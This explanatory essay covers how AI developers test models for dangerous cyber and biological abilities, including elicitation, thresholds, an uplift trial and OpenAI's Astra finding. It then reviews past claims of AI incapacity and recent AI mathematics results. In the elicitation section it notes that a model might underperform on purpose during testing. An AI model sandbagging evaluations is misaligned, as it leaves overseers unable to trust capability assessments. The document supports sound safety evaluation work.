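1. Describe who might do the harm, by what method and to what target. One of their examples is a technical person without security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
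2. Begin with the easiest ways of doing serious harm. If the model cannot help with these, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.
3. Identify the abilities that the attack requires, which here are finding a flaw and exploiting it.
4. Choose a proxy task for each ability, meaning a harmless task that testers can run and score. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a string of characters hidden in a test system.
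5. Set a threshold by finding out how well people do. In the example, the threshold is the score of a cybersecurity apprentice.
6. Test the model without its safeguards, after a serious effort to get its best performance.
7. If the score stays below the threshold, conclude that the model does not raise the non-expert to the level of an apprentice.

The proxy task should be easier than the real attack, so that any system able to help with the attack would pass. Failure is then good evidence that the system cannot help. If the system passes, the developer can no longer use the test to argue that it lacks the ability, but the pass does not show that the system is dangerous, because finding a planted flaw in a small test program is much easier than breaking into a power station.

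Several of the steps can go wrong. The second assumes that a model that fails at easy attacks will also fail at hard ones, but models' abilities are uneven, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on Apple's puzzles showed. The third assumes that the attacker needs the model both to find flaws and to exploit them. Someone who can buy information about an unpatched flaw only needs help exploiting it, so a model that is bad at finding flaws could still be useful.

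Goemans and colleagues list further weaknesses. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on, and governments keep some attack methods secret. Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. But harm could happen faster than the monitors can react, and a developer cannot take back a model whose weights anyone can download.

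### Getting the best performance out of a model

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to perform at its best. It makes a test more likely to detect an ability the model has, so a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The easiest method is to improve the prompt. A model may fail because it misread the instructions or stopped too early. Testers therefore try different prompts on a set of practice tasks, read the records of failed attempts and fix causes of failure unrelated to the ability.

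Tools help because a model that can only write text cannot check its work. If the harness lets it run a program, read the error message and try again, as a real attacker would, it may complete a task it would otherwise fail.

Repeated attempts reveal abilities that a model shows only occasionally. Attackers can often tell when an attempt has worked, for example because a locked system opens, so they can use a model that usually fails. Testers should give the model at least as many attempts as the attacker described in the safety claim could make.

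Further training can bring out an ability that no prompt has revealed. Molmo2, for example, learned to follow the cups after three minutes of further training. Such training can also remove a model's habit of refusing, which otherwise hides what the model knows. A model might also underperform on purpose, which would make its failures weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

Expert help matters most in long tasks. If a model gets nine of ten steps right, an automatic test records a failure, while an expert can correct the wrong step and see that the rest works. But the help given in the test has to match the claim. If the claim is about a novice working alone, success with an expert's help does not refute it, although it suggests the model is close.

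Goemans and colleagues say that the amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. A modest effort may be enough to support a claim about amateurs. For sophisticated attackers, they say, testers would ideally continue until no known method is likely to improve the model's performance much, and outsiders would then review the records. Even this may not be enough against a state, which might train the model on a secret collection of security flaws.

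### Room for later improvement

Testers also cannot try methods that nobody has invented yet. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend setting thresholds well below the level at which the model would be dangerous, so that it can improve somewhat after release without reaching that level.

The margin may have to be large. Two changes to the settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 25 percentage points, with no change to the model. The margin also shrinks as prompts and harnesses improve. If these improvements add five points every three months, a 20-point margin lasts a year, and the developer has to repeat the assessment before then.

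Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent on an internal test made from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 per cent. On this test, better elicitation would have to add about 29 points to overturn the conclusion that Claude Opus 5.5 cannot replace them. But that margin depends on the 85 per cent figure, which is Anthropic's own estimate of how a model that does not yet exist would perform.

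A margin becomes hard to measure when models pass almost every test. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had reached the top of many of the concrete tests, much as newer models have outgrown METR's longest tasks. It also reports that Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include more kinds of evidence, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

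### "Cannot rule out" and "has reached"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its policy on dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

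- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI based its announcement on preliminary tests from the preceding days and on the opinions of experts. Astra had done so well that the company could no longer defend an inability argument. That is different from finding that Astra met either condition. Suppose a company considers an ability ruled out if its probability is below 5 per cent and established if it is above 95 per cent. A model with a 30 per cent chance of having the ability probably lacks it, but the company cannot rule it out. (OpenAI did not publish any such figures.)

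A developer can also be unable to rule out an ability because its tests are poor or because it hasn't run any. So a developer's statement that it can't rule out an ability is informative only together with the reason, which in Astra's case was strong results.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI had therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' programs. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and combined them into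 working attacks.

A working attack on an unknown flaw is very unlikely to be a memorised answer or a lucky guess, so it shows the ability directly. Deciding whether the condition is met still takes some judgement, because it mentions "many" critical systems and OpenAI's published examples come from browsers and one operating system. But inferring from these examples that the model can attack other well-protected software is a much smaller step than inferring from a capture-the-flag score that it can carry out a real attack. *Safety overview* (2026) records that OpenAI kept the determination when it released the model two days later.

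OpenAI took precautions before the finding. In August it had paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and had begun to monitor all of the model's work as an agent. Anthropic also took precautions under uncertainty in 2025. According to a summary of its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the help with weapons that its policy describes at a level called ASL-3, so it released the model with that level's safeguards.

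Once OpenAI had found the ability, its case for releasing Astra had to rest on safeguards and on the model's behaviour. OpenAI reports that, in a test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. With refusals alone, about one such request in 12 would get through. OpenAI also uses automatic filters, monitoring and limits on who may use the most advanced functions.

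### A trial with few successes

Testing a model on proxy tasks does not show how much it helps a person. An uplift trial measures this more directly by comparing people who work with a language model to people who work without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory.

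Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models were the best of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

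The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of those without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

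The trial had too few successes to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them, a difference that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. But only 6.6 per cent of the people without language models succeeded. At that rate, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17 per cent.

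Suppose someone thinks a doubling and no effect are equally likely, then learns only that the difference was not statistically significant. That result would occur about 95 per cent of the time if there were no effect and 64 per cent of the time if there were a doubling, so the probability of a doubling falls only from 50 to about 40 per cent. A trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling would need more than 400 people in each group.

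After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 out of 1,000 novices would succeed at the core tasks without a language model, these figures correspond to 87 successes with one (interval 46 to 155).

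Other results also suggest some benefit. Among participants with language models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and they did so about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the group with language models. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and people who used language models more did not do better at growing cells.

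To rule out a meaningful effect, a study has to first specify the smallest effect that would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below it. This trial rules out a tenfold increase for the people and models it covered, but not a doubling. Even in a careful trial, finding no significant difference does not establish that there is no important difference.

The elicitation was also modest. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of those who could upload pictures for a model to examine never did. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better tools. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps together. Being easier than the real task is desirable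 in a proxy task, but the tasks were still so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished, which left little room to see a difference between the groups.

### Anthropic's finding on new weapons

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns developing new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, because the model was about as capable as earlier ones it had treated the same way. The company concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

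Part of the evidence was that Opus 5.5 did about as well in the tests as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. The rest came from red-teaming, in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. They found that Opus 5.5 had trouble producing new ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts. It also made scientific mistakes that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts. The tests covered the model without the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products.

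Expert findings about what stands in a model's way are better evidence than a low score alone, because testers can check whether the next model still has the same weaknesses. But these findings depend on how well the experts drew out the model's abilities and on their judgement of what a new weapon would require. Nobody can directly measure how likely such a search is to find the ability when it is present, because there is no model known to have it that the search could be tested on.

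The finding also bears mainly on whether the model can replace experts, and much less on whether it can help them, since experts may catch the mistakes that users without expertise miss. In June 2026, Anthropic called its judgement on CB-2 "much less clear" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The same is probably true of Opus 5.5, which performs about as well as Mythos 5.1, a model that did slightly better than Mythos 5 on the automated tests. Anthropic places Opus 5.5 below the threshold but still restricts access to some of the model's biology research abilities.

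Whether a model falls below a threshold therefore depends on the threshold's exact wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' policies, CB-2 used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since version 3.3 of the policy, a model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading the new condition is harder to meet, so a model could fit the old description and still count as below CB-2. Comparing findings from before and after the change requires checking which wording applied.

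Anthropic cleared two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, largely by comparing them with stronger models that had not reached CB-2. This saves a lot of expert time, and Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 in this area. The inference is sound if the stronger model is at least as good at every ability that the harm requires. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic still placed it below the threshold because it had difficulty using those predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on longer research tasks.

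## How past claims of incapacity turned out

Since the 1950s, critics have made claims about what computers cannot do, and several of the most famous claims turned out to be false. In most of these cases, the critic had established something true, which usually held up, and then inferred something much broader from it.

### A theorem about perceptrons and a guess about larger networks

A perceptron is an early neural network that adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such a network cannot do certain simple tasks, whatever its weights. The standard example is exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1.

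1. If both bits are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so t is at least 0.
2. If only one bit is 1, the output must be 1, so a and b are each greater than t.
3. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t. The perceptron therefore outputs 1 when both bits are 1, which is wrong.

Exclusive or is the parity of two bits. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of n bits only if at least one of the features it weighs depends on all n bits.

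Adding a second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether two are, and a third subtracts the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that larger networks could do this, but they doubted that studying them would lead anywhere. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called explaining or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. They presented it as a guess, but many later readers did not treat it as one. Guerzhoy points out that on this broader reading their argument is about what is feasible at the available scale rather than what a network can represent.

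In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method of calculating how each weight in a network with several layers affects the error. Their networks learned exclusive or and small cases of parity, and all current language models descend from these networks. The guess in *Perceptrons* (1969) that adding layers would be fruitless was therefore wrong, though the book's theorem about perceptrons still holds.

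### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and early machine translation researcher, argued in a 1960 survey that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The pen must be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Many languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to know which is meant. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out.

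Bar-Hillel showed that grammar and a dictionary are not enough for translation, because a translator also needs to know roughly how big things are. That is still true. He considered giving the computer an encyclopedia of such facts, but dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical" because there are too many of them. He assumed that people would have to write the facts down for the machine, and did not foresee that language models would learn a great deal of such knowledge from ordinary text.

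His own sentence is no longer a good test, because it appears in many textbooks that the models have probably read. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of similar puzzles from 2012, is somewhat better evidence. In one puzzle, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the task is to say what "it" refers to. By 2019, language models answered about 90 per cent of the puzzles correctly.

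Bar-Hillel's claim held up well as a forecast for his own time. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and computers took decades to reliably resolve ambiguities like the one he described. He also set a high standard: machines had to match a professional translator with nobody correcting the result. Nobody has shown that they can do this for every kind of text.

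### Chess and the ten-year forecast

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, overestimated what computers would soon be able to do. In a lecture published in 1958, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Neither had happened by 1968. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they still could not.

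In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked optimistic forecasts about AI and observed that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People have retold the story ever since as the defeat of a man who said computers would never play chess, but Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965.

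He did have a general argument, though. A chess master, he said, senses which part of the board matters and then calculates a few lines of play. A program that follows explicit rules has no such sense, so it has to examine the alternatives one by one, and their number grows exponentially. With about 35 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead (three by each player) means examining about 1.8 billion sequences.

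The growth in possible move sequences is real, but it was a weaker obstacle than it looked. Alpha–beta search, a simple rule for skipping moves that cannot affect the final choice, cuts the 1.8 billion sequences to about 86,000 in the best case. Computers also became much faster. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, some thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

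Dreyfus was right about their deadline and about how masters play, but he wrongly assumed that only the human method could work. Programs could even learn a sense for promising moves. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used a neural network trained on games against itself to choose which moves to examine. It beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

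### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper argued that training on text alone cannot lead to learning of meaning, and illustrated this with a well-known thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands but is brilliant at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. Bender and Koller thought it might get away with small talk. But if the other islander wrote that a bear was attacking and asked how to make a weapon from some sticks, they thought the octopus would have no useful answer, because it wouldn't know what the words refer to.

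Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning depends on their definition of meaning as a relation between words and something outside language that a speaker wants to communicate. Someone who has only had access to the words has only one side of that relation, so no test result could refute the claim. But it covers fewer systems than it used to. Guerzhoy notes that Bender and Koller leave open whether models could learn meaning from pictures as well as text, or from programs together with their expected outputs, and developers now train most leading models on such material.

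The predictions about tasks did much worse. Bender and Koller based the one about simple addition on GPT-2's mistakes, generalising from one weak model to a whole class. OpenAI published its results for GPT-3 in May 2020, two months before the conference where Bender and Koller presented their paper. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right, although it got only about a tenth of the five-digit ones.

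Current models can also give sensible advice about bears, which refutes the prediction for any system trained on text at the scale developers use. The result is less decisive for the octopus, which had only overheard two people chatting, because the models were trained on a great deal of text about bears and weapons.

### Original mathematics

When ChatGPT was new, many mathematicians assumed that language models could retrieve known results but not do original mathematics. One of them admits in *When machines do math*, published in The Indian Express, that this assumption "has not aged well". More cautious sceptics made claims about the present. Scientific American, for example, described AI as "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math", which may well have been true at the time.

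On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four neighbours at that distance. A grid gives more pairs if the unit is longer than the spacing. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65 spacings. Shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit gives nearly 8n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the best such grid, so the maximum number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than n.

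The model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. It treated the grid as a number system and replaced it with more complicated systems of ever higher dimension, which contain far more directions in which two points can be one unit apart. It then projected the points onto the plane.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check of this result, with a simplified proof that its nine co-authors verified. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

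Whether the model was original depends on what "original" means. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, said people had missed the construction because finding it required spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove something Erdős believed, persisting in generalising the old grid, and knowing the relevant number theory. The model did all of this, but largely with existing tools. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because he thought a proof of the conjecture would have required a major new idea.

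So the claim that language models cannot produce new mathematics of value is false. Schneier's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* claims only that no AI has yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The unit-distance result is consistent with this narrower claim.

### A test on unpublished problems

The unit-distance proof doesn't show how often AI systems can solve research problems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured this in *First Proof Second Batch*, using ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their research but not published. Four AI systems each had 24 hours to work without human help, and about 30 experts graded the anonymous answers. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system solved six or seven problems, depending on whether borderline answers count,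 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five.

Weeks earlier, Abouzaid and colleagues had given the same problems to several leading models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5, with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of them. Anyone who stopped testing then could have reported that current AI could not solve research problems of this kind.

The referees also found consistent weaknesses. The systems did best when a problem resembled a published result, and they often wrote out the routine steps in detail but gave too little detail on the hardest one. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

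The next round surpassed these results within months. On 14 October, First Proof (2026) reported that the best system had solved nine of ten new problems and that each problem had been solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that a system built on Claude Opus 5.5 solved three problems but submitted nothing for five. The new rules gave negative marks for wrong answers, so the missing submissions may reflect caution as well as inability. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking changed.

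### What Gowers still found weak in August

In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems, along with computer-checkable versions of the proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that none had been peer reviewed and that mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem. Until they do, these results are weaker evidence than the unit-distance proof.

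In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called the ten results extraordinarily impressive and asked what the models still did badly. He noticed that their most famous successes were mostly examples or counterexamples, but doubted that this was the real explanation, because almost every proof involves searching for an example of some kind. He guessed that models do well when the best method is to try a great many fairly standard ideas until one works.

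He thought people still had a better "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere, which matters when there are too many possibilities for even a computer to explore. He based this partly on his own experience of discussing open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. It often reported reducing his question to a narrower one, but after five such reductions there was still no obvious progress. He suggested two reasons. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models get few examples of how people abandon them, and a system that can search widely has little need to learn to search well.

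Dreyfus thought chess programs lacked this same ability, but Gowers drew a much more careful conclusion about language models. He thought they would probably acquire it quite soon. He also said in advance what would convince him: a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had considered. Such a commitment prevents a sceptic from redefining "original" after each success. The Decoder nevertheless summarised his post as calling the models poor creative thinkers, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*.

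### Rising scores and open problems

Benchmark scores have risen just as quickly. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The best AI score was 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and OpenAI reported 95.0 per cent in September 2026. On Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5 per cent to 97.6 per cent in 14 months. The first score is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43, so they are not strictly comparable, but faulty problems cannot account for most of the rise.

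These problems have known answers. Results differ on open problems, even for the same model. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collected 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra did on four sets of problems in September and October 2026.

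| Problems | Number | Share solved | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 | 97.6% | Known answers |
| Solved but unpublished research problems | 10 | 70% | Expert referees |
| Open problems in mathematics and physics | 82 | 14% | Average of several evaluators' verdicts |
| Open Erdős conjectures | 68 | 3% | Verified solutions only |

The other four models solved none of the Erdős conjectures. Astra also disproved a third, but the result did not count because its $405 cost was over budget.

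Companies tend to announce their models' successes without giving the number of attempts. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed in its August announcement how many other problems the model had failed to solve. The company's release of 6 October is more informative. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that it contains results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372, or about 6 per cent of those attempted. Only 42 per cent of the results have complete computer-checked proofs, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three results. If most of the results hold up, they count against the idea that models mainly find counterexamples, since only 78 are counterexamples.

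Claims of success need checking as much as claims of incapacity do. In October 2025, OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE, the model had instead found existing solutions in the literature, and Weil deleted the post.

### What the record supports as a base rate

The famous cases of sceptics being wrong about AI are a biased sample, because a refuted claim makes a better story than one that is still true. They therefore don't show that sceptics are nearly always wrong. Suppose critics make 1,000 claims and AI refutes 100 of them. If people remember half of the refuted claims but only one in twenty of the others, they will remember 50 refuted claims and 45 that still stand, so the refutation rate will look like 53 per cent when it is really 10 per cent.

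A system that does a task refutes the claim that AI will *never* do it, but only a proof can confirm such a claim. A list of settled claims without proofs would therefore show sceptics to be wrong every time, even if they were right about almost everything. Proven claims skew the record the other way. Turing's theorem and the perceptron theorem still hold after every advance in AI, because no advance can refute a correct proof.

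Claims with a deadline are a fairer test, since either side can be proved wrong. Simon and Newell's predictions about chess and mathematics did not come true in time. Doubts about what AI would achieve in the near future have often been right, as Bar-Hillel's were, and mistaken forecasts of success continued after the 1960s. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after that.

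Another fair method is to fix a list of tasks first and then count how many of them models later do well. BIG-Bench Hard lists 23 tasks on which earlier models had done worse than people, and Codex beat the human raters on 17 of them. Together with the results on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, this supports a fairly strong base rate for tasks that have short questions and easily checked answers and that people can already solve. Low scores on such tasks have recently tended to last only a year or two, so a forecast that one will stay low needs a specific reason.

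AI systems have solved a much smaller share of the problems on harder lists. In April 2026 Bloom published his ten favourite Erdős problems, partly to show that Erdős problems are not all trivial. OpenAI's model solved one of them, the unit-distance problem, a month later. Ten problems is a very small sample, and this one solution is little evidence about the other nine.

The record cannot show that AI will eventually master every task. Even if AI had mastered all of ten tasks chosen at random, up to 26 per cent of the remaining tasks could stay out of reach, at 95 per cent confidence. The tasks AI has mastered are also not a random sample, because developers work first on tasks with clear answers and plenty of practice material, and AI probably masters those soonest.
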